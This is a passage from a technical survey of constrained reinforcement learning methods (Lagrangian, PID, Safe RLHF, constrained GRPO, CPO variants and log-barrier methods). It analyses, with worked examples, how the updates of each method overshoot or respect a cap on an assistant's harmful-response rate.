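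*Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gave the first regret bound without cancellation for a Lagrangian method. The method needs a policy already known to be safe, and each update takes a lot of computation. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) changed the updates so that the policies themselves converge, not just their average. One of its two methods uses "optimistic" gradients, which correct each step by the change in the gradient since the previous step. The other regularises the problem with a bonus for randomness in the policy and a quadratic penalty on the multiplier.

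Müller and colleagues extended the regularised method to several constraints and to a CMDP that the learner has to explore. With a regularisation strength $\tau$ and a shared step size $\eta$, the multiplier's update becomes

$$\lambda_k = \big[(1-\eta\tau)\,\lambda_{k-1} + \eta\,(J_C(\theta_k) - d)\big]_+,$$

so a small fraction of the running total leaks away each time and old violations gradually stop counting. In the assistant example, a leak of 10% per night makes the swings shrink by about 5% a night. But the rate then settles at 2.1% instead of 2%, because the multiplier needs a permanent small violation to replace what leaks out. The leak therefore has to get weaker as the run gets longer, and this makes the guarantee slow. Müller and colleagues prove that the sum of positive violations over $K$ episodes grows no faster than about $K^{0.93}$. The fraction of clearly unsafe episodes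 does go to zero, but to halve the bound on the average violation, the learner needs more than 16,000 times as many episodes. They consider the bound pessimistic, and with step sizes tuned by hand their simulations converged much faster.

The obvious way to remove the remaining violation is to aim below the limit. FlexDOME, an algorithm by Zuo and colleagues, does this by adding a safety margin to the regularised updates. The margin is wide early in training, when estimates are poor, and narrows later. Earlier methods chose margins that would cover the violations in total, which works only if errors may cancel. FlexDOME's margin shrinks no faster than the estimation and optimisation errors, so it covers them episode by episode. The sum of positive violations then stays nearly constant however long training runs, but the reward approaches its optimum more slowly. FlexDOME can still break the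 limit early on, and its proof and experiments cover only CMDPs with small, finite sets of states and actions. Müller and colleagues note that some violations are unavoidable without further assumptions, because a learner that knows nothing about an action cannot tell whether it is safe without trying it.

### Multipliers that react sooner

Four years before Müller and colleagues' result, Stooke and colleagues had tried to damp the swings with a tool from control engineering. A running total of past errors is what engineers call integral control. On its own it is slow to react and prone to overshoot, so most industrial controllers add a proportional term, which responds to the current error, and a derivative term, which responds to its rate of change. The combination is known as PID control. With $\Delta_k = J_C(\theta_k) - d$, the multiplier becomes

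$$\lambda_k = \Big[K_P\,\Delta_k + K_I\,I_k + K_D\,\big[J_C(\theta_k) - J_C(\theta_{k-1})\big]_+\Big]_+, \qquad I_k = [I_{k-1} + \Delta_k]_+.$$

The proportional term adds a multiple of $\nabla J_C \nabla J_C^\top$ to $A$ in the spring equation, which can only increase the damping. The derivative term is active whenever the cost is rising, so it can raise the multiplier before the policy reaches the limit. It is zero when the cost is falling, so it never slows a recovery.

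With $K_P = K_I = 1$ and no derivative term, the assistant's rates are 1.5%, 2.5%, and 2.5%, then stay at 2.0%. The proportional term ends the cycle, but it doesn't prevent the first two violations, even though the constants happen to fit the problem exactly.

Stooke and colleagues tested the rule with PPO on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. With the integral term alone, they saw swings or slow-settling overshoot on most tasks. On one task with a four-legged robot and a cost limit of 50, raising $K_I$ made the swings faster and smaller until they disappeared, but it also lowered the reward because the multiplier began to jump between extremes. With $K_P$ at 0.25 or 1, most swings shrank to the level of the noise once $K_I$ was above 0.0001, and rewards stayed fairly high up to a $K_I$ of 0.1. On all four tasks where they measured the total amount by which costs exceeded the limit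 during training, proportional control lowered that total whenever $K_I$ was below 0.1. In a separate run, the derivative term removed the remaining overshoot.

In a simulation by Müller and colleagues, the learning rate changed how fast the cost swung but not how far, which seems to contradict this. The likely reason is that they changed the step sizes of the policy and the multiplier together, while Stooke and colleagues changed only the multiplier's. In the assistant example with small steps, the height of the swings is proportional to $\sqrt{\eta/K_I}$, which stays the same if both step sizes change by the same factor.

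PID control is a heuristic and comes with no bound on violations. Its two new terms respond directly to the latest measurements, so they also respond to noise. Stooke and colleagues therefore smoothed the signals. For the proportional term, they put 95% of the weight on the previous average. At that setting, the average takes about 14 updates to reflect half of a sudden jump in cost, which brings back some of the delay the term was supposed to remove.

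The idea has a counterpart in later theory. In its simplest form, an optimistic gradient step on the multiplier is the same as proportional-integral control with $K_P = K_I$, and *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* includes a convergence proof for a method of that type.

### Safe RLHF

The multiplier reached language models with Dai and colleagues' Safe RLHF. Its reward model learns from pairs of responses. If annotators preferred response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ for a prompt $x$, training raises the probability

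$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Only the difference between two scores matters here, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing. A cost limit needs a fixed zero point. Annotators therefore also labelled each response as harmful (+1) or harmless (−1), and the cost model learns from both the comparisons and the labels. PPO then maximises the reward score minus $\lambda$ times the cost score, with a KL penalty for moving away from the reference model. The multiplier's update uses the average cost score.

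Dai and colleagues gave no convergence rate. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Kline and Wei, 2026) proves that two Lagrangian algorithms of this kind converge to the best constrained policy. The algorithms use human feedback directly instead of learning reward and cost models, but they have the same problem with the zero point. People can compare two conversations for the policy update, but updating the multiplier requires them to judge whether a single conversation is acceptable.

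These updates don't remove the swing. The multiplier in Safe RLHF still responds to past costs, which are now scores from a learned model. If that model scores harmless answers as harmful, the multiplier rises in response to violations that never happened.

### When one multiplier changes every weight

Adding a multiplier to GRPO is less simple than it looks. For each prompt, GRPO samples $G$ responses, subtracts their average reward and divides by their standard deviation. The obvious way to add costs is to mix them into the reward first,

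$$S_i = \lambda_R R_i - \sum_k \lambda_k C_{k,i}, \qquad A_i = \frac{S_i - \bar S}{\sigma_S},$$

and to train on the result $A_i$, called the advantage. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show what this does to the multipliers. Let $Z_{R,i}$ and $Z_{k,i}$ be the reward and the $k$-th cost after each has been standardised separately. Then

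$$A_i = \tilde\lambda_R Z_{R,i} - \sum_k \tilde\lambda_k Z_{k,i}, \qquad \tilde\lambda_j = \lambda_j\,\frac{\sigma_j}{\sigma_S}.$$

The effective weight on component $j$ is $\tilde\lambda_j$ rather than $\lambda_j$. It depends on how much component $j$ varies among the responses to a given prompt, and on $\sigma_S$, which depends on every multiplier and on how the components vary together.

For example, suppose a prompt has eight responses and each of two kinds of harm occurs in one response, so each cost has a standard deviation of 0.33. Suppose also that the reward has a standard deviation of 1, all three signals are uncorrelated, and $\lambda_1$ rises from 1 to 4 while $\lambda_R$ and $\lambda_2$ stay at 1.

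| Component | Effective weight at $\lambda_1 = 1$ | Effective weight at $\lambda_1 = 4$ |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.91 | 0.59 |
| First cost | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| Second cost | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The first multiplier has quadrupled, but its effective weight is only 2.6 times what it was. The penalty on the second kind of harm has fallen by a third, although its multiplier has not changed.

The distortion comes from combining many prompts. Each prompt has its own $\sigma_S$, so a higher $\lambda_1$ shrinks the contribution of prompts where the first cost varies a lot and barely changes the others. Girgis and colleagues describe the distortion as a change in the relative weighting of the other components. That isn't quite right within a single group of responses, because all the weights share the same denominator and the ratio of reward to second cost is about 3 in both columns.

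Their fix is to standardise each component first and to apply the multipliers afterwards:

$$A_i = \lambda_R Z_{R,i} - \sum_k \lambda_k Z_{k,i}.$$

Each multiplier is now the weight that takes effect. In Girgis and colleagues' method, raising one multiplier still means lowering others, because they always add up to 1, but this is deliberate and works the same way for every prompt. The new update no longer follows the original Lagrangian exactly, as the researchers acknowledge, because a cost that rarely varies now counts as much as one that varies a lot.

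The two versions were compared on three problems. In a small grid world with limits of 1% on stepping into lava and on running low on battery, the mixed version brought both rates almost to zero and kept them there, though its multipliers were small. With the separated version, the rates rose towards their limits. In a driving benchmark, a vision-language model had to satisfy each of three safety rules 99% of the time. By contrast with the grid world, the mixed version's multiplier for staying on the road rose almost to its maximum, yet compliance on the real test scenes reached only 88.7%, against 92.8% for the separated version. Neither met the target on these scenes, which were chosen to be hard. PPO with a multiplier avoided collisions more often than either (98.6% of scenes, against 95.7% for the separated version), but made less progress along the route.

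The third experiment used school mathematics, rewarding short answers and treating correctness as one of the constraints. For a model with 7 billion parameters, separating the components raised accuracy from 73.1% to 88.7%, about the same as PPO with a multiplier (89.1%). None of the three experiments measured harmful responses. The theorems describe how an update responds to a multiplier but don't bound the violations during training.

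*Faithful GRPO* (Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues, 2026) uses the same separation to make a vision-language model's written reasoning agree with its final answer. The share of inconsistent answers fell from 24.5% to 1.7%, and accuracy improved slightly. The method counts consistency only for correct answers, because otherwise the model could meet the constraint by reasoning coherently to wrong ones. Both GRPO methods adjust their multipliers from the current violation alone, without the proportional and derivative terms that Stooke and colleagues proposed.

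Even with separate standardisation, a model cannot learn from the cost to refuse a prompt if all eight of its responses are harmful. Each response then has the same cost as the average, so the cost gradient for that prompt is zero however large the multiplier is. The model in the earlier example always answers the same 20 harmful prompts out of 1,000 and always refuses the rest, so its responses to any one prompt are all harmful or all harmless. If its rate is over the limit, the multiplier will keep rising, but GRPO will have no cost gradient to correct the model until some responses to the same prompt start to differ in cost.

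### A fixed penalty in place of the multiplier

CS-RLHF, the method proposed in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, does away with the changing multiplier. It maximises

$$J_R(\theta) - \lambda\,\big[J_C(\theta) - d\big]_+$$

with a fixed $\lambda$. The penalty is zero inside the feasible set and grows in proportion to the violation outside it. Being very safe earns nothing extra, so violations and margins cannot cancel within the objective.

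The guarantee rests on a short argument. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy that maximises the penalised objective and $\pi^*$ the best feasible policy. Since $\pi^*$ pays no penalty, $\hat\pi$ must score at least $J_R(\pi^*)$, and therefore

$$\big[J_C(\hat\pi) - d\big]_+ \le \frac{J_R(\hat\pi) - J_R(\pi^*)}{\lambda}.$$

By the theorem, the violation is at most $\varepsilon$ if $\lambda \ge R_{\max}/\varepsilon$, where $R_{\max}$ bounds the absolute value of the reward. This follows if rewards are never negative. If they can be as low as $-R_{\max}$, the gap between the two policies can reach $2R_{\max}$, and the argument only bounds the violation by $2\varepsilon$. For rewards from 0 to 10 and a permitted violation of half a percentage point, $\lambda$ has to be at least 2,000. In the experiments, $\lambda$ is a fixed "moderate" value chosen without reference to $R_{\max}$, so the theorem doesn't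 guarantee that the trained models meet the bound.

The theorem also assumes that training has found the best policy and that the expected cost is known exactly. The learner has to estimate the cost from a batch, and the penalty applies only when that estimate is above the limit. Suppose the assistant's true rate is 2.5%. About a third of batches of 400 responses will contain 8 or fewer harmful ones, an estimated rate of 2% or less. On those updates the penalty is zero, and the policy follows the reward gradient alone, which takes it further over the limit.

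Even with exact measurements, the penalty starts only after a violation. With a fixed penalty of 3, the assistant's rate cycles through 1.5%, 2.5%, and 0.5%. This cycle is better than the multiplier's in one respect, because no running total builds up and the policy turns back at once. The rate can exceed the limit by no more than a single upward step, which would be at most 0.1 points with a step size of 0.1.

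The other half of the method is a new cost model, trained only on labels of harmful or harmless. Rankings can outweigh labels in training because five responses give ten comparisons but only five labels, and a harmless response that loses its comparisons can be scored as harmful. In one example, the Safe RLHF cost model scores a refusal as unsafe, apparently because it contains the words "dangerous" and "unethical". Human evaluators preferred CS-RLHF in about 60% of comparisons with existing methods, though that figure reflects both the new cost model and the new penalty. The new cost model agrees with human safety judgements about 92% of the time. The 8% disagreement is four times the assistant's 2% allowance, so a model could satisfy the penalty exactly and still be over the limit by human judgement.

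## Why trust-region methods overshoot despite their guarantee

Lagrangian methods react to a violation after it has happened. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) instead predicts the constraint cost of each update and looks for steps predicted to stay within the limit. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) presented it as the first policy search algorithm to guarantee that neural-network policies satisfy their constraints throughout training. In later tests by other researchers, CPO often finished above its limit.

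### How CPO chooses a step

The cost advantage $A_C(s,a)$ is the extra future cost that the current policy $\pi$ expects after action $a$ in state $s$, compared with its usual behaviour there. If the learner knew which states a new policy $\pi'$ would visit, it could calculate the change in expected cost exactly by averaging $A_C$ over those states. It only has data on the states that $\pi$ visited, so CPO averages over those instead:

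$$\max_{\pi'} \; \mathbb{E}\big[A_R(s,a)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_C(s,a)\big] \le d, \qquad \bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi) \le \kappa.$$

Here $A_R$ is the reward advantage, the states come from the old policy, and the actions come from the new one. The last condition is the trust region, which keeps the two policies similar enough that they should visit roughly the same states.

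This problem is still too hard to solve for a neural network. CPO therefore replaces reward and cost with straight-line approximations and the KL divergence with a quadratic one. With reward gradient $g_R$, cost gradient $g_C$ and margin $m$, the step $\Delta$ solves

$$\max_\Delta \; g_R\cdot\Delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_C\cdot\Delta \le m, \qquad \tfrac12\,\Delta^\top F \Delta \le \kappa,$$

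where $F$, the Fisher information matrix, describes how fast the KL divergence grows in each direction. The problem is convex, and its solution has the form

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\nu}\,F^{-1}\big(g_R - \lambda\, g_C\big).$$

However many weights the network has, the only unknowns left are two multipliers, $\lambda$ for the cost limit and $\nu$ for the trust region. CPO calculates both from scratch at every update instead of accumulating past violations, so it avoids the delay that makes Lagrangian methods oscillate.

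CPO's approximations may be poor over a full step, so it runs a line search that shortens the step until the cost and KL divergence estimated from the same batch are within their limits.

Sometimes the policy is so far over the limit that no step inside the trust region can bring the predicted cost back to $d$. This happens when the excess is greater than $\sqrt{2\kappa\, g_C^\top F^{-1} g_C}$, the largest predicted reduction the trust region allows. CPO then takes a recovery step,

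$$\Delta = -\sqrt{\frac{2\kappa}{g_C^\top F^{-1} g_C}}\;F^{-1} g_C,$$

which lowers the cost as much as possible and ignores the reward.

### The worst-case bound

Using the old policy's states introduces an error, and Achiam and colleagues prove a limit on it. If an update solves the first problem above exactly, then

$$J_C(\pi') \;\le\; d + \frac{\sqrt{2\kappa}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

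where $\epsilon_C$ is the size of the new policy's average cost advantage in the state where it is largest.

In one experiment, a simulated humanoid had a cost limit of 10, with $\gamma = 0.995$ and $\kappa = 0.01$. The factor in front of $\epsilon_C$ is then about 5,629. If $\epsilon_C$ is 0.01, the bound on cost is 66. If $\epsilon_C$ is 0.034, the bound exceeds 200, the highest discounted cost possible when the cost per step is at most 1, so it rules nothing out. The bound would keep the excess over the limit to 1 only if $\epsilon_C$ were below 0.00018.

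The bound is this loose because of the $(1-\gamma)^2$ factor, which reflects how a small change in behaviour can lead to very different states in a long task. An assistant that answers single requests doesn't have this problem because its answers don't affect which prompt it gets, so $\gamma$ is effectively zero and the error term disappears. It still has errors from linear approximation and sampling.

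Achiam and colleagues also derived an update that never breaks the limit if all its inputs are exact. It adds the worst-case error to the predicted cost before comparing it with $d$. In the humanoid setting, with $\epsilon_C$ fixed at 0.01 and a margin of 1, this would allow a KL divergence of about 0.000003 for a step with no predicted change in cost, roughly 3,000 times smaller than the 0.01 they used. They expected such steps to be too small in practice, so CPO drops the error term and relies on the trust region. CPO therefore guarantees only that the cost stays approximately within the limit, even when its inputs are exact.

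### Estimates in place of exact values

The bound assumes exact costs, gradients and advantages, but CPO estimates all of them, including the margin, from one batch. If the assistant has a 5% cap and a true harmful-response rate of 4.5%, but the rate in the batch is 4.0%, CPO estimates a margin of 1 point. If the trust region is wide enough, it takes a step that uses the whole margin. Even with an exact gradient and no curvature, this step raises the true rate to 5.5%. The line search doesn't catch the error because it relies on the same 4.0% estimate.

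Achiam and colleagues acknowledged that CPO may "take a bad step and produce an infeasible iterate", so it needs a recovery step. They tested it on a point mass, a four-legged robot and a humanoid, using batches of 50,000 or 100,000 time steps. Some tasks rewarded running in a circle while staying inside a narrow strip, and others collecting apples while avoiding bombs. The constraint cost settled close to the limit in every task, whereas a Lagrangian baseline with the same trust region sometimes went well over it.

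In all but one task, however, they constrained an inflated cost, which was the true cost plus a learned estimate of the probability of entering an unsafe state soon. Their main results also report the inflated cost rather than the true one. In a separate comparison of true costs, CPO came close to the limit without the addition and did better with it, so part of the good result came from this added safety margin.

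CPO is also sensitive to the estimated cost gradient. When Achiam and colleagues used complete sampled returns, the estimates for the more complex robots were much too large and CPO took unsafe steps, so they switched to a setting that relies more on the critic. Noise may have been the cause, since a learner that steps against a noisy cost gradient tends to overestimate how much the cost will fall.

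Researchers had disputed by 2021 that CPO keeps a policy safe throughout training, but *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) still describes it that way. *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* (2020) points to errors in the estimated gradient and in the Hessian, the matrix that defines the trust region. *Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization* (2021) reports that CPO is less robust than its own method to errors in predictions of future cost. It also presents evidence that backtracking can explain why earlier methods nearly satisfied their constraints. If so, CPO's results depend more on recovering from violations than on predicting future cost.

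### Safety Gym and later comparisons

Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced Safety Gym in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) and ran several constrained algorithms on it. Stooke and colleagues, including CPO's lead author, report that simple Lagrangian algorithms did as well as CPO or better on this benchmark. *Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) cites the same benchmark as evidence that approximation errors make CPO miss its limits. In that paper's experiments, CPO failed to satisfy the constraint on all four tasks, though it earned the highest reward on two environments.

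In *GUARD* (2023), a later benchmark, CPO and its relatives were also less safe than Lagrangian methods, especially with robots that have many joints. The CPO family still kept its rewards high, even on complex tasks.

Belouadah and colleagues report the cost for each of four navigation tasks, averaged over the last 100 of 500 training rounds, with a cost limit of 25. PPO-Lag is the standard Lagrangian baseline.

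| Task | CPO | PPO-Lag | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarButton | 33.3 | 25.8 | 23.4 |
| CarGoal | 27.4 | 26.8 | 24.0 |
| PointButton | 25.0 | 24.1 | 24.4 |
| PointGoal | 26.9 | 22.0 | 23.7 |

CPO had a higher cost than PPO-Lag on all four tasks and earned more reward on only two, CarButton and PointGoal. It finished below the limit of 25 on some running tasks, with costs of 19.6 for a four-legged robot and 18.3 for a humanoid, but above it, at 28.1, with a one-legged hopper. A method that aimed accurately at the limit would have finished close to it wherever the constraint binds.

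### CSPO: stepping part of the way back

CSPO is a Lagrangian method with an extra correction, and it stops updating on a batch once the KL divergence passes a cap. The correction starts from the shortest step that would bring the predicted cost back to the limit. If the policy is over the limit by $v$, CSPO aims for

$$\Delta = -\alpha\,\frac{v}{\|g_C\|^2}\,g_C,$$

where $\alpha$ is the fraction of the violation to remove. The length of this step is $\alpha v/\|g_C\|$. Where the cost is twice as steep, the step is half as long, which reduces the risk of overshooting. An ordinary multiplier does the opposite, because it pushes harder where the gradient is larger.

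Belouadah and colleagues avoid $\alpha = 1$, which would aim the step exactly at the boundary, because gradients are noisy. This makes the return to the boundary slower. They also show that a single update is sure to reduce the violation only if the violation exceeds a threshold proportional to $1/\alpha$. Below that threshold, the effect of the reward may be stronger than the correction, and the multiplier has to reduce the remaining violation.

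CSPO addresses the multiplier's delay and the wrong size of its corrections, but it is still sensitive to noise. If the noise in the cost gradient has the same average squared length as the gradient itself, the estimate of $\|g_C\|^2$ is on average twice the true value, and the correction removes only about half of what it should. Belouadah and colleagues smooth and clip this term, but they note that sparse costs can still make it unreliable.

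In the last 350 training rounds on PointGoal, CSPO was over the cost limit in 66 rounds on average, against 112 for PPO-Lag, and got back under it in 3.1 rounds rather than 7.1. On PointButton it recovered faster than PPO-Lag but spent more rounds over the limit, 104 against 83. This fits CSPO's design, because the extra correction is zero until the estimated cost exceeds the limit, so it shortens violations but doesn't prevent them. Although CSPO's final average cost on PointButton was 24.4, it was over the limit in about 30% of those 350 rounds.

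### SB-TRPO: mixing reward and cost directions

*SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) addresses a different weakness of CPO, which is that it gives up reward in its recovery steps. The paper covers tasks where any violation is unacceptable, so the cost limit is zero.

Suppose a robot can enter a room containing both a reward and a hazard. The best policy enters the room and avoids the hazard. But the quickest way to reduce the cost may be to stop entering the room, and a recovery step does not account for the lost reward. Wagner and colleagues construct a small example of this kind in which CPO never finds the best policy, even with exact calculations.

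SB-TRPO asks for only a fraction $\beta$ of the largest cost reduction possible within the trust region. It computes one step that is best for reward, $\Delta_R$, and one that is best for cost, $\Delta_C$, then combines them:

$$\Delta = (1-\mu)\,\Delta_R + \mu\,\Delta_C.$$

Since both steps lie within the quadratic trust region, any mixture of them does too. SB-TRPO uses the smallest $\mu$ that achieves the required reduction. Suppose the reward step would raise the predicted cost by 1 point and the cost step would lower it by 2. With $\beta = 0.75$, the required reduction is 1.5 points, so $\mu$ is 0.83.

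Wagner and colleagues compared SB-TRPO with ten baselines on seven tasks from Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. These are three of the tasks, with a cost limit of zero throughout:

| Task | Measure | SB-TRPO | CPO | PPO-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | Episodes without a violation | 99% | 99% | 86% |
| | Reward | 7.5 | 1.0 | 8.7 |
| Point Goal | Episodes without a violation | 68% | 86% | 47% |
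| | Reward | 2.4 | −1.5 | 2.8 |
| Car Goal | Episodes without a violation | 66% | 82% | 45% |
| | Reward | 2.1 | −0.9 | 2.6 |

On the two Goal tasks, SB-TRPO is less safe than CPO but learns to do the task, which CPO doesn't. The mixture recovers reward that CPO loses but doesn't make the forecasts more accurate. SB-TRPO's guarantee that each update improves the policy also assumes exact gradients and a sufficiently short step. All the methods still violate constraints on the harder tasks, which Wagner and colleagues attribute partly to rare costs and noisy gradients. They assess only the trained policy and assume that training takes place where violations do no harm.

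CPO is safer than PPO-Lag here, the reverse of their ranking at a limit of 25. One likely reason is that a limit of zero leaves no margin for CPO to overestimate. Any violation in a batch puts the estimate over the limit, and CPO switches to reducing violations.

### FCPO: a penalty inside the trust region

FCPO, the method that Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, propose, removes the need for a separate recovery step. It applies the same kind of penalty as CS-RLHF, but to the predicted cost:

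$$\max_{\pi'} \; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\mathbb{E}\big[A_R(s,a)\big] - \sigma\,\Big[J_C(\pi) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\mathbb{E}\big[A_C(s,a)\big] - d\Big]_+ \quad \text{subject to} \quad \bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi) \le \kappa.$$

FCPO's penalized problem has a solution even when the policy is far over the limit, because a violation lowers the score instead of ruling a policy out. If the penalty weight $\sigma$ is large enough and a feasible step exists, the solution is the same as with a strict limit. The worst-case bound contains the same error term as CPO's, plus any violation the penalty leaves in the predicted cost. FCPO therefore handles the case where no feasible step exists, but it still relies on the old policy's states and on estimates from samples.

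Sun and colleagues tested FCPO against CPO and three other baselines on eight Safety Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25. FCPO met the limit on six tasks but exceeded it on the two Goal tasks, where its costs of 29.8 and 31.4 were slightly above CPO's 26.5 and 30.3. On a swimming task, FCPO had a lower cost than CPO (19.4 versus 26.7) and a higher reward (147 versus 39). These figures come from trained policies that always take their preferred action, so they don't measure violations during training. The training results are more favourable to CPO than those in most other papers, because CPO rarely exceeded the limit after the initial exploration.

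They also varied the penalty weight from 5 to 40, but neither task came within the limit. The cost ranged from 27.3 to 33.5 on PointGoal and from 29.3 to 29.9 on CarGoal. A more likely explanation than a weak penalty is that the predicted cost was already close to the limit while the true cost was above it. If the penalty had been too weak, the larger weights should have helped more.

### What a smaller trust region changes

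None of these repairs makes the measurement of the margin more accurate. The obvious alternative, shrinking the trust region, reduces the error from curvature. Making CPO's steps one tenth as long requires a KL cap about 100 times smaller.

A short step limits how far an error in the measured margin can move the true rate in one update, but it doesn't make the error smaller. Suppose the assistant's true rate is at its 5% cap and 400 of its responses are checked before each update, which gives a standard error of 1.09 points. If each update can close the whole measured gap, the rates of successive models vary around the cap with a standard deviation of 1.09 points. If an update can move the rate by at most 0.1 points, errors from many batches partly cancel, and the standard deviation falls to about 0.26. About half of the models still exceed the cap, though by smaller amounts, and going from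 4% to 5% takes at least ten updates.

Short steps also make CPO lose more updates to false alarms. CPO takes a recovery step, which ignores the reward, whenever the measured excess is larger than one update can correct. A model exactly at the cap would trigger a recovery step about 18% of the time with updates of up to 1 point, and about 46% of the time with updates of up to 0.1 points.

Averaging over many small steps reduces only random errors, not the bias of a judge that overlooks harmful answers.

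## Barrier methods that stay inside the limit at every step

CPO lets a step use the whole measured margin, so it can cross the limit whenever that measurement is too high. Barrier methods use at most half of a deliberately low estimate of the margin. They also add a term to the objective that pushes the policy away from the limit as the margin shrinks.

### The log barrier

For $K$ constraints with margins $m_i(\theta) = d_i - J_{C_i}(\theta)$, the log-barrier objective and its gradient are

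$$B_\eta(\theta) = J_R(\theta) + \eta \sum_{i=1}^{K} \log m_i(\theta), \qquad \nabla B_\eta(\theta) = \nabla J_R(\theta) - \sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{\eta}{m_i(\theta)}\,\nabla J_{C_i}(\theta).$$

The constant $\eta > 0$ sets the strength of the barrier. When the margins are wide, the cost terms are small and the updates mainly increase the reward. As a margin approaches zero, its term grows without bound, and the gradient pushes the policy away from that limit.

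The barrier's gradient has the same form as the gradient in a Lagrangian method, with $\eta/m_i$ in place of the multiplier. This weight depends only on the current margin and is largest when the policy is closest to the limit, whereas a Lagrangian multiplier adds up past violations and therefore reacts late. *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Usmanova, As and colleagues, 2022) shows that where the barrier's gradient is almost zero, the policy almost satisfies the standard conditions for a constrained optimum, with $\eta/m_i$ as the multipliers.

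In the earlier example of the assistant with a 2% cap, each extra percentage point of harmful responses adds one unit of reward. With $\eta = 0.1$, the slope of the barrier objective at a rate of $c$ percent is $1 - 0.1/(2-c)$, which is 0.8 at a rate of 1.5%, zero at 1.9% and −1 at 1.95%. The best policy under the barrier therefore has a rate of 1.9% and earns 0.1 units less reward than a policy at the cap. A smaller $\eta$ would reduce this loss but leave a thinner margin.

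The method works only if no step crosses the boundary, and the barrier alone doesn't guarantee that. With a step size of 1, the assistant's rate would jump from 1.5% to 2.3% in one update. The margin would then be negative and its logarithm undefined, but the gradient formula would still give $1 + 0.1/0.3 \approx 1.33$, which pushes the rate even higher.

### Steps that use at most half the margin

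LB-SGD (log-barrier stochastic gradient descent), the algorithm that Usmanova and colleagues propose, chooses its step length to prevent this. It applies the same cap on step length that Ni and Kamgarpour use, with confidence bounds $\underline m_i$ on the margins and $\bar b_i$ on the slopes of the costs. If $\hat g_B$ is the estimated barrier gradient, the step is $\psi\,\hat g_B$ with

$$\psi = \min\left\{\frac{1}{\hat M},\;\; \min_i \frac{\underline m_i}{\sqrt{M \underline m_i} + 2\bar b_i}\cdot\frac{1}{\|\hat g_B\|}\right\}, \qquad \hat M = M + \sum_{i=1}^{K}\left(\frac{10M\eta}{\underline m_i} + \frac{8\eta\,\bar b_i^2}{\underline m_i^2}\right).$$

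The part with the square root is the cap. It uses at most half of the margin because, with $s = \sqrt{M\underline m}$ for a single constraint, a step of length $\underline m/(s+2\bar b)$ can raise the cost by at most

$$\bar b\,\|\Delta\| + \frac{M}{2}\|\Delta\|^2 \;=\; \underline m \cdot \frac{4\bar b^2 + 2\bar b s + s^2}{2\,(4\bar b^2 + 4\bar b s + s^2)} \;\le\; \frac{\underline m}{2}.$$

The other part, $1/\hat M$, ensures the step raises the barrier objective. The barrier curves more sharply near the limit, so $\hat M$ grows roughly with the inverse square of the margin and the steps get very short.

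With exact measurements, the rule gives the assistant these five nights:

| Night | Harmful-response rate | Margin (points) | Weight on cost, $\eta/m$ | Change for the next night (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50% | 0.50 | 0.20 | +0.25 |
| 2 | 1.75% | 0.25 | 0.40 | +0.05 |
| 3 | 1.80% | 0.20 | 0.49 | +0.03 |
| 4 | 1.82% | 0.18 | 0.57 | +0.02 |
| 5 | 1.84% | 0.16 | 0.63 | +0.01 |

The rate rises slowly towards 1.9% and never passes it. The Lagrangian method started from the same 1.5% and exceeded the cap on the second night.

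Noisy measurements make the rule much harder to apply. If the true rate is 1.5% and the learner checks 400 responses at a time, about a quarter of batches will contain 8 or more harmful responses, which puts the measured margin at zero or below. The estimated weight $\eta/m$ is then infinite or has the wrong sign. In their experiments, Usmanova and colleagues replace any measured margin below a small positive number with that number. The confidence bound is stricter than the measured margin. The standard error is 0.61 points, so a bound 2.5 standard errors below the true margin of 0.5 points would be at −1.0, and no step could be certified as safe. Raising the bound to 0.25 points would take about 15,000 responses.

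Earlier methods for staying feasible while learning an unknown constraint mostly relied on Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model of the constraint and tries only settings that the model predicts are safe. The computation these methods need can grow exponentially with the number of parameters. On a test problem with four parameters, LB-SGD took 0.8 seconds, compared with 41 and 213 seconds for two Bayesian methods, but it may stop at a local optimum.

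Ni and Kamgarpour extended LB-SGD to CMDPs. Cutting episodes short biases the estimates in this setting, so they widened the confidence bounds to cover that bias. Under further assumptions about the policy class, they also proved that the last iterate comes close to the best feasible policy overall. In a grid world, they compared their method with IPO, an earlier barrier method with a fixed step size, and with a regularised Lagrangian method. All three stayed feasible, but IPO and the Lagrangian method did so only after their step sizes were tuned by hand.

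A barrier can also enforce a limit on the probability of failure. In *A learning-based approach to stochastic optimal control under reach-avoid constraint*, Ni and Kamgarpour (2024) consider a system that must, with at least a given probability, reach a target without entering an unsafe region. They add a flag to the state that records whether the system has succeeded, failed or done neither yet. The probability of success is then the expected value of a final score that is 1 if the flag shows success and 0 otherwise, so the log-barrier method applies to this requirement as it does to any other constraint.

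### A floor under the margin

Halving a margin never brings it to zero, but ten halvings in a row would shrink it from 0.5 points to about 0.0005. The permitted steps would shrink too, and measuring the margin would take far more samples. The barrier's push away from the limit has to stop the margin from shrinking before that happens.

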